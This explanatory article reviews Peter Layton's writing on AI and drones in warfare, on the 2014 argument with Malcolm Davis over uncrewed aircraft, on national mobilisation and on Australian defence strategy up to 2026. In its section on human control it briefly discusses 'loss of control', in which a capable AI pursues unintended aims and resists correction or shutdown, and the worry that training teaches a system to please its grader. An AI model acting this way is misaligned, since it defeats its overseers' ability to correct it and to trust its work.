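Rossiter and Layton also warned that groups of uncrewed submarine hunters could weaken nuclear deterrence by threatening the missile submarines that a nuclear power relies on to retaliate. Layton had not weighed this risk in his 2021 sea chapter, where he described tracking submarines with uncrewed vessels only as a good way to protect a fleet.

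The reviews were favourable. Hughes found the book balanced and informative, and thought its two predictions would "dispel any fears" of a future like the *Terminator* films. The predictions can't do that, because they cover only the most likely robots in the near to medium term, not what more capable machines might do later. Hughes also noted the authors' view that AI which keeps learning is unpredictable and could change war most in the long run.

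Jeremy Lewis, who is retired from the US Army, recommended Rossiter and Layton's book to policymakers, strategists, practitioners and senior leaders in *Book Review*, and noted its real-world examples and clear explanations (Lewis, 2025). The library magazine *Choice* named it an Outstanding Academic Book. Publicity for the book quotes praise from C. Dale Walton in *Comparative Strategy* and from Frank Hoffman of the US National Defense University, but leaves out any criticisms reviewers made. No substantially critical review has come to light.

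### The forecast about general AI

Layton's forecast that general AI was several decades away now looks wrong. He also mentioned predictions of an AI "autumn", in which progress would level off, but it did not. By late 2026, the leading general-purpose models could solve open problems in mathematics, write large programs and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They fit neither of Layton's 2021 descriptions of machine learning, as having "minimal reasoning capability" and as unable to transfer what it learned in one field to another.

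They do not yet meet his definition of general AI, which is matching people at every task in every field. He was also writing about the near to medium term, and armed forces could buy only narrow systems at the time. Even so, the estimate of "several decades" now looks far too long.

Much of "find and fool" would hold even if AI became more general than Layton forecast. Cheap sensors, decoys, jamming and expendable machines will matter however capable AI becomes, and better AI should improve both the finding and the fooling. His more reassuring conclusions are in doubt because they depend on AI staying narrow. For example, he expected AI to fit into existing ways of fighting, suggested that autonomous weapons might matter less than some people feared, and thought a drone could not support a pilot as a human wingman does.

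The argument for human–machine teams also needs better evidence. Layton relied on Garry Kasparov's observation, published in 2010, that teams of people and computers beat even the strongest chess computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. People may remain useful for longer in war because it is much less orderly than chess, but that difference also means chess was never good evidence for using such teams in war.

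The most capable models, however, run in large data centres, while a cheap drone has a small chip, limited power and a radio link that an enemy can jam. Layton's assumption of narrow AI may therefore hold longest for the small machines that are most numerous in his concepts.

### Unreliability and human control

Layton argued that AI should not be trusted on its own because its training data may not resemble the battlefield, enemies will try to deceive it, and its accuracy declines as the world changes. A system that keeps learning in use can also go wrong quickly. Microsoft shut down its experimental chatbot Tay after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to post racist messages. Older automated weapons had also failed. The Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and the Phalanx naval gun once engaged a cloud of decoy material instead of the incoming missile. Layton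 concluded that AI is not a technology people can "set and forget".

He described three levels of control. A person "in the loop" must authorise the machine's actions, a person "on the loop" supervises and can step in, and with people "out of the loop" the machine acts alone. His land and air defence concepts keep people in or on the loop. For warships under missile attack, however, he expected crews to move from supervising the system to letting it act alone as the number of missiles rose. This is understandable because a crew may have only seconds to react, but it removes the human check from a kind of system he had called unreliable. He also warned that people supervising a machine that rarely fails can become passive monitors.

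His main argument for human control was practical. In his article for RUSI, he wrote that poorly performing AI would be of limited military use "irrespective of law of war and ethical issues". This may well persuade commanders, but a commander who kept people involved only because AI made mistakes would have little reason to do so once it made fewer than they did. Layton's air chapter gives a more durable reason, that people should be "responsible and accountable" for choosing targets and approving attacks, but he gave it much less attention.

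AI safety researchers use "loss of control" for a different problem, in which a highly capable AI pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Layton's clearest known comment on anything like this is in the introduction to *Algorithmic Warfare*, where he set aside stories of robots fighting a final battle against humanity because the technologies involved "remain distant". The 2021 paper excludes the problem because it considers only narrow AI, and the failures it describes are those of faulty or deceived tools.

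Layton came closest to the problem of loss of control in 2018, when he raised a doubt about machines that learn to give pleasing explanations. Safety researchers have a similar worry, that training can teach a system to satisfy whoever is grading it instead of doing what they want. Rossiter and Layton raised a related danger, that commanders in a very fast war may feel they have little choice but to let machines monitor the enemy and start the response. No paper has come to light from 2025 or 2026 in which Layton returns to loss of control or revises his forecast. His 2026 conference talk was about the production and mix of aircraft, missiles and drones.

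## Commentary on Australian defence policy

Layton also writes articles on Australian defence for think-tank and news websites. Most respond to a recent event or government document, and in many he asks whether Australia has the people, money and equipment to do what its government says it will. He also discusses such shortages in his longer papers on national mobilisation.

### The argument over uncrewed fighters

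In January and February 2014, Layton argued about uncrewed aircraft with Malcolm Davis, then an assistant professor of international relations at Bond University, on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website. The argument began with *A Strategist retrospective*, which Layton wrote in November 2012 and the site reprinted on 3 January 2014.

Most of the US Air Force's fighters dated from the Reagan build-up of the 1980s, and Layton thought the fleet would keep shrinking because budgets were falling while the price of each aircraft rose. Between 2001 and 2012 the US Navy bought 349 Super Hornets, while the Air Force paid far more for 179 of the more advanced F-22s. Precision weapons also let fewer aircraft do the same work. Layton wrote that "maybe" the dominance of crewed fighters was slowly ending and affordable uncrewed aircraft from smaller companies would take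 over during that decade and the next. He thought America's allies might have a real problem if this did not happen.

In *The decline in USAF fighter capability and the unmanned future* (2014), Davis pointed out that the uncrewed combat aircraft then in development were subsonic and short-ranged, and that an enemy could jam or hack their radio links. Iran claimed to have captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone by hacking it in 2011. Davis expected crewed fighters to remain necessary for many years, and asked whether 100 F-35s would be enough for Australia as China grew stronger.

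In his answer of 30 January, Layton argued that uncrewed aircraft can stay over an area far longer than crewed ones, can be stealthier, and can be risked more readily. He added that a drone that survives long enough to locate a target doesn't need a bomb, because a ship, aircraft or launcher hundreds of kilometres away can fire the missile. On uncrewed fighters he was closer to Davis than the dispute suggests, concluding "Not just yet". He expected drones to carry out more and more of the attacks on ground targets over the next decade, and thought air-to-air combat might take another decade or so.

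Davis's second reply, *The future of Airpower and the strategic outlook* (2014), urged caution until such aircraft had proved themselves at every level of conflict. He argued that success over Afghanistan proved little because the enemy there had no sophisticated air defences. Against a well-armed country, he wrote, a slow Predator drone would be a "clay pigeon", and its long endurance would only expose it for longer. He recalled that air power enthusiasts in the 1950s thought missiles had made guns on fighters unnecessary, a mistake that badly hurt the US Air Force over North Vietnam.

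A week later Layton added his own condition, that Australia first needed a "compelling strategic pull". New technology and the example of similar countries were not enough reason to buy. The government's 2016 Defence White Paper then announced that Australia would acquire armed uncrewed aircraft within a decade. Layton wrote a paper for the Chief of Air Force that year, and the Williams Foundation (2016), an Australian air power group, described its ten propositions about such aircraft as the centrepiece.

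Later wars have partly supported each man's argument. In 2025 Israel had to attack Iran's air defences before relying on drones, which fits Davis's caution. The Zelenopillya attack, less than six months after the exchange, fits Layton's distinction between finding targets and hitting them. But both men were mostly arguing about large, costly aircraft. Davis's remark that a drone is hardly a throwaway item was true of a Reaper but not of the small drones that Russia and Ukraine now use up by the thousand.

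By about September 2023 Layton no longer hedged his view that warfighting robots were coming. In *Danger Will Robinson warfighting robots fast approaching*, an article for the Lowy Institute's Interpreter, he discussed two events from the previous week. Australian-made cardboard drones had attacked a Russian airbase, and the Pentagon had announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of fairly cheap autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. He now based his case on price. Australia's Triton surveillance drone, a decade-old design, cost A$180 million, so the country could afford only a few. He argued that China could bring far more ships and aircraft than the United States to a war over Taiwan, and that cheap robots might offset that advantage.

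Layton concluded that militaries built around people were "suddenly going bankrupt". He compared the moment to 1906, when the British battleship *Dreadnought* made every existing warship obsolete. The comparison is too strong, because Replicator was still a plan, unlike the finished *Dreadnought*. It is also hard to reconcile with the slow adoption that he and Ash Rossiter predicted in their book the following year.

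### Preparing for a war nobody can predict

Cheap drones help in a long war only if a country can keep making them, and it has to prepare to do so before it knows what the war will be like. Layton's papers on mobilisation address this problem. Mobilisation moves people, money and materials from civilian life into the war effort. Layton (2020), in *National Mobilisation During War*, distinguished mobilisation, which covers everything before the factory gate, from logistics, which runs from the gate to the front line.

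Layton sorted nine cases into four possible futures rather than trying to predict the next war. He borrowed these futures from the Australian Defence Force, which had taken them from the Dutch armed forces. The futures differ in how much power states have and in whether states cooperate or compete.

| Future | Conditions | Cases | How the country mobilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented | Weaker states compete; globalisation declines | Australia, 1914–18 and 1939–41 | Sent forces overseas, ran short of merchant ships, borrowed |
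| Multipolar | Strong states compete in rival blocs | Australia, 1942, 1943–45 and 1951–56 | Put home defence first, supported allies, raised taxes |
| Multilateral | Strong states cooperate | Australia in East Timor, 1999–2000, and Iraq, 2003 | Sent forces overseas, used allies' supplies, borrowed |
| Networked | Weaker states rely on companies and civil groups | Wrigley Report, 1990; United States, 1939–41 | Stressed home defence, let civilians lead, raised taxes |

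Layton uses the First World War to warn against doing too much. Australia had almost five million people, and half of its eligible white men enlisted. About 60,000 Australians died. By September 1918 the army was disbanding battalions because it could not fill them. The economy shrank by 9.5 per cent between 1914 and 1920, and income per person did not return to its 1914 level until 1938.

In most of the nine cases, the main limit was the number of workers. A government can move them between the army, factories and farms, but it can't quickly produce more. In 1943 Australia needed to return men from the forces to agriculture. Layton thought 75,000 might have been sensible, but the War Cabinet settled on 40,000. Timing is just as hard to judge. A country may lose if it converts its economy to war production too late, but converting too early stops the growth that would have supported a larger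 effort later.

Layton therefore recommended flexible plans, but he acknowledged that a government that prepares a little for many wars will start more slowly in any one of them than a government that prepared thoroughly for that war. He did not say how much speed a government should give up for this flexibility, which is what planners have to decide.

The four futures help planners consider more than one war, but they are less reliable as a guide to a particular one. Layton acknowledged that he placed the cases by judgement, and no actual Australian mobilisation fits the networked future. He also advised readers in a hurry to choose the future that matched their problem and go to the relevant chapter. This is risky because, by his own account, Australia moved from the fragmented future to the multipolar one within weeks of Japan's attacks in December 1941. A planner who had chosen correctly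 in 1940 would soon have been using the wrong chapter.

The following year, after drought, bushfires, floods and the pandemic, Layton extended the idea to disasters in *Being prepared for unprecedented times* (2021), with support from the Defence Department's mobilisation directorate. The paper compares strategy with risk management and opportunism, the two alternatives to grand strategy in his book, and with resilience, which means absorbing a shock and recovering quickly. Mobilisation starts before the event under strategy and risk management, as when a state prepares for the bushfire season, and afterwards under resilience and opportunism. He concluded that only risk management needs constant preparation.

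People were again the resource that all four approaches had in common. Layton suggested that Papua New Guinea, whose population is growing fast, might provide some of the people for regional disaster relief and for Australian farms. But Papua New Guinea is among the ten countries most at risk of disaster in the ranking he cited, so it might need those people at home when Australia wanted them. He later returned to the need for people in *Mobilising Australia's workforce for national defence in time of war*, where he complained that the usual picture of mobilisation, with huge factories turning out tanks, emphasises material when people are essential to every kind of mobilisation.

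Layton's most practical advice is in *Jump starting wartime national industrial mobilisation*, which the Defence Department's site The Forge published in March 2026. Australia and Canada were slow to mobilise industry at the start of the Second World War. The United States was much faster, but its armed forces ordered so much that the orders interfered with one another and slowed deliveries. Layton wanted the military to write its first wartime orders in peacetime, after checking what industry could make, and to accept that they would be partly wrong. He also wanted governments to recruit business people years before a war. Essington Lewis, who ran Australia's munitions production very successfully, had spent about two decades studying the problem before his appointment.

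If the military can't match its orders to a strategy, Layton's fallback is to order as much as industry can make of whatever might be needed. This works against the rest of his advice. He conceded that it would be wasteful, and it also looks very much like the American over-ordering that he had just described as a cause of delay. His limit of what is "feasible" would help if planners knew where that limit was.

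### From two grand strategies to many links

The shortage of people was also one of Layton's main complaints about the first National Defence Strategy, which he reviewed for RUSI in *Australia's First National Defence Strategy*. The government issued the strategy in 2024 with a plan to spend A$330 billion on equipment over ten years. It called its approach a "strategy of denial", meaning that Australia should be able to stop others projecting military power against it from the seas to the north. Layton found the document more sophisticated than the review that preceded it. But the forces were some 4,400 people short, and he saw only marginal attempts to fix this, so Australia was buying equipment it would not have the crews to operate.

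He also thought the document failed to explain how the new equipment would deter anyone. For two years, ministers had described two grand strategies, one of balancing against China alongside the United States and one of engaging with the region's smaller countries. The document alluded to the first only occasionally and omitted the second. Later in 2024, in *Australia's Grand Strategies and the Royal Australian Air Force*, he argued that the two strategies required different things of the air force, and that a service of its size would struggle to meet both sets of requirements at once.

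By May 2025, Layton wanted to replace Australia's two grand strategies, alliance with the United States and engagement with Southeast Asia and the Pacific. In *Time to change Australia's grand strategies*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argued that both were nearing their end. He wrote that American foreign policy had become "capricious" and that Washington might soon press its allies to cut their ties with China, Australia's largest trading partner. He also argued that engagement focused on the wrong regions, since most of Australia's fastest-growing trade was with countries elsewhere, such as India, Japan and South Korea.

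His alternative was "complex interdependence", a term from international relations for a world in which countries have many official and unofficial ties and bargain over them. Australia would build trade, investment, military and social links with many countries so that losing any one would do limited harm. Good universities, for example, would attract foreign students and so create ties with their home countries. Australia would also try to ensure that breaking a link would hurt the other country. He thought shared values would not be enough because they count for little in a crisis. Governments would use subsidies, tax credits and regulation to steer business towards the sturdier links.

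The first half of the proposal is sensible and fits Layton's years of writing about unpredictable wars, because a country with many suppliers does not need to know which one will fail. The second half is harder to carry out. Australia's partners can also spread their links, and the more they do so, the less they will need Australia. China is also so much larger that dependence between the two countries may favour Beijing. Layton had described China's economic coercion of Australia in his 2021 paper.

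He also overstated the danger. Two-way trade in goods is worth about 40 per cent of Australia's GDP, and he warned of "losing almost half" of GDP. But the trade figure adds imports to exports, and imports are not part of GDP. Although losing the trade would be a disaster, the figure does not measure how severe it would be.

Layton described the new grand strategy as a blend of the two old ones, although in 2019 he had warned against blending types. He could have avoided the contradiction by calling it a form of engagement, the type in which he had placed economic interdependence in his 2019 paper for the Pentagon programme. He did not say whether the old rule was too strict or the new proposal breaks it.

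### The 2026 National Defence Strategy

The defence minister, Richard Marles, launched the second National Defence Strategy on 16 April 2026. Layton's response first appeared in The Conversation. Its headline, quoted by Defence Connect, said the strategy "feels written for a bygone era". In the Australian Naval Institute's reprint, *NDS*, he calls it a "warmed-up version" of the 2024 strategy and says it seems to ignore the worsening war in Ukraine, the wider war in the Middle East and America's unpredictable military actions. No later article by him on the strategy has been found.

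The government promised an extra A$53 billion over ten years and said this would take defence spending to 3 per cent of GDP. Layton attributed the figure partly to "accounting sleights of hand". The only problem he explained was that NATO, whose members face similar American demands, counts the cash a country spends each year, not the money in its long-term plans. This is a fair warning against treating a promise as spending, but it does not show that the 3 per cent figure is wrong, because he did not identify the accounting changes or give his own figure.

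Layton expected the war with Iran to push up inflation, and doubted that the budget for running and crewing existing ships, aircraft and vehicles would be enough. If it fell short, the government might have to take money from new equipment. He welcomed a missile system that can shoot down ballistic missiles, though Australia will wait years for it behind other buyers. He also welcomed the Ghost Bat aircraft and the Ghost Shark and Speartooth underwater vehicles, all uncrewed and made in Australia, but was disappointed at how little funding they would receive compared with crewed warships, submarines and armoured vehicles.

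The Point's *Budgetary make-believe* (2026) was harsher. It dismissed the government's reasons for the spending as unsupported assertions, including its premise that threats to Australia had grown. Layton accepts that premise but criticises the government for doing too little about those threats.

Other analysts viewed the strategy more favourably. Rory Medcalf of the Australian National University's National Security College called it a "big step forward", but said it left Australia still catching up. The Perth USAsia Centre, a foreign policy think tank, found real changes in the strategy. The government had put more money into uncrewed systems, missile defence and long-range strike because of the recent wars, and had recognised the risk of relying on a few advanced machines. But the centre expected uncrewed spending to keep favouring small numbers of high-value systems such as Ghost Bat.

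On this evidence, "warmed-up" is too dismissive. Layton noted that the strategy drew a lesson about uncrewed systems from Ukraine and the Middle East, so it did not ignore those wars. He also complained that the nation was "largely missing" from a national strategy. Yet the Perth USAsia Centre identified a key shift in the expectation that Australian industry would be able to expand at the start of a conflict. Layton had written about such expansion three weeks earlier, but his article does not mention this expectation. The government had not yet said how the expansion would work, so he could reasonably have called it unfinished.

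Layton's argument about fuel was stronger. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese missed the launch because he was in Asia securing fuel shipments, and Layton argued that new equipment may be pointless without enough fuel to run it. A late tanker from Singapore had apparently disrupted a large air exercise in Darwin as early as 2018. Defence had tested low-carbon aviation fuels since then but had no plans to produce them on a large scale.

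His last objection was that the strategy discussed the American alliance as if Donald Trump had never taken office. Medcalf shared this concern. He found it awkward that Marles cited the Trump administration's strategies as proof of its commitment to the region, when those documents and later American actions also gave reasons for doubt. The year before, Layton had proposed treating the United States as one important link among many. He has not explained how that would fit with Australia's plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its agreement with Britain and the United States. The submarines are the largest item in the defence budget and depend on American help.
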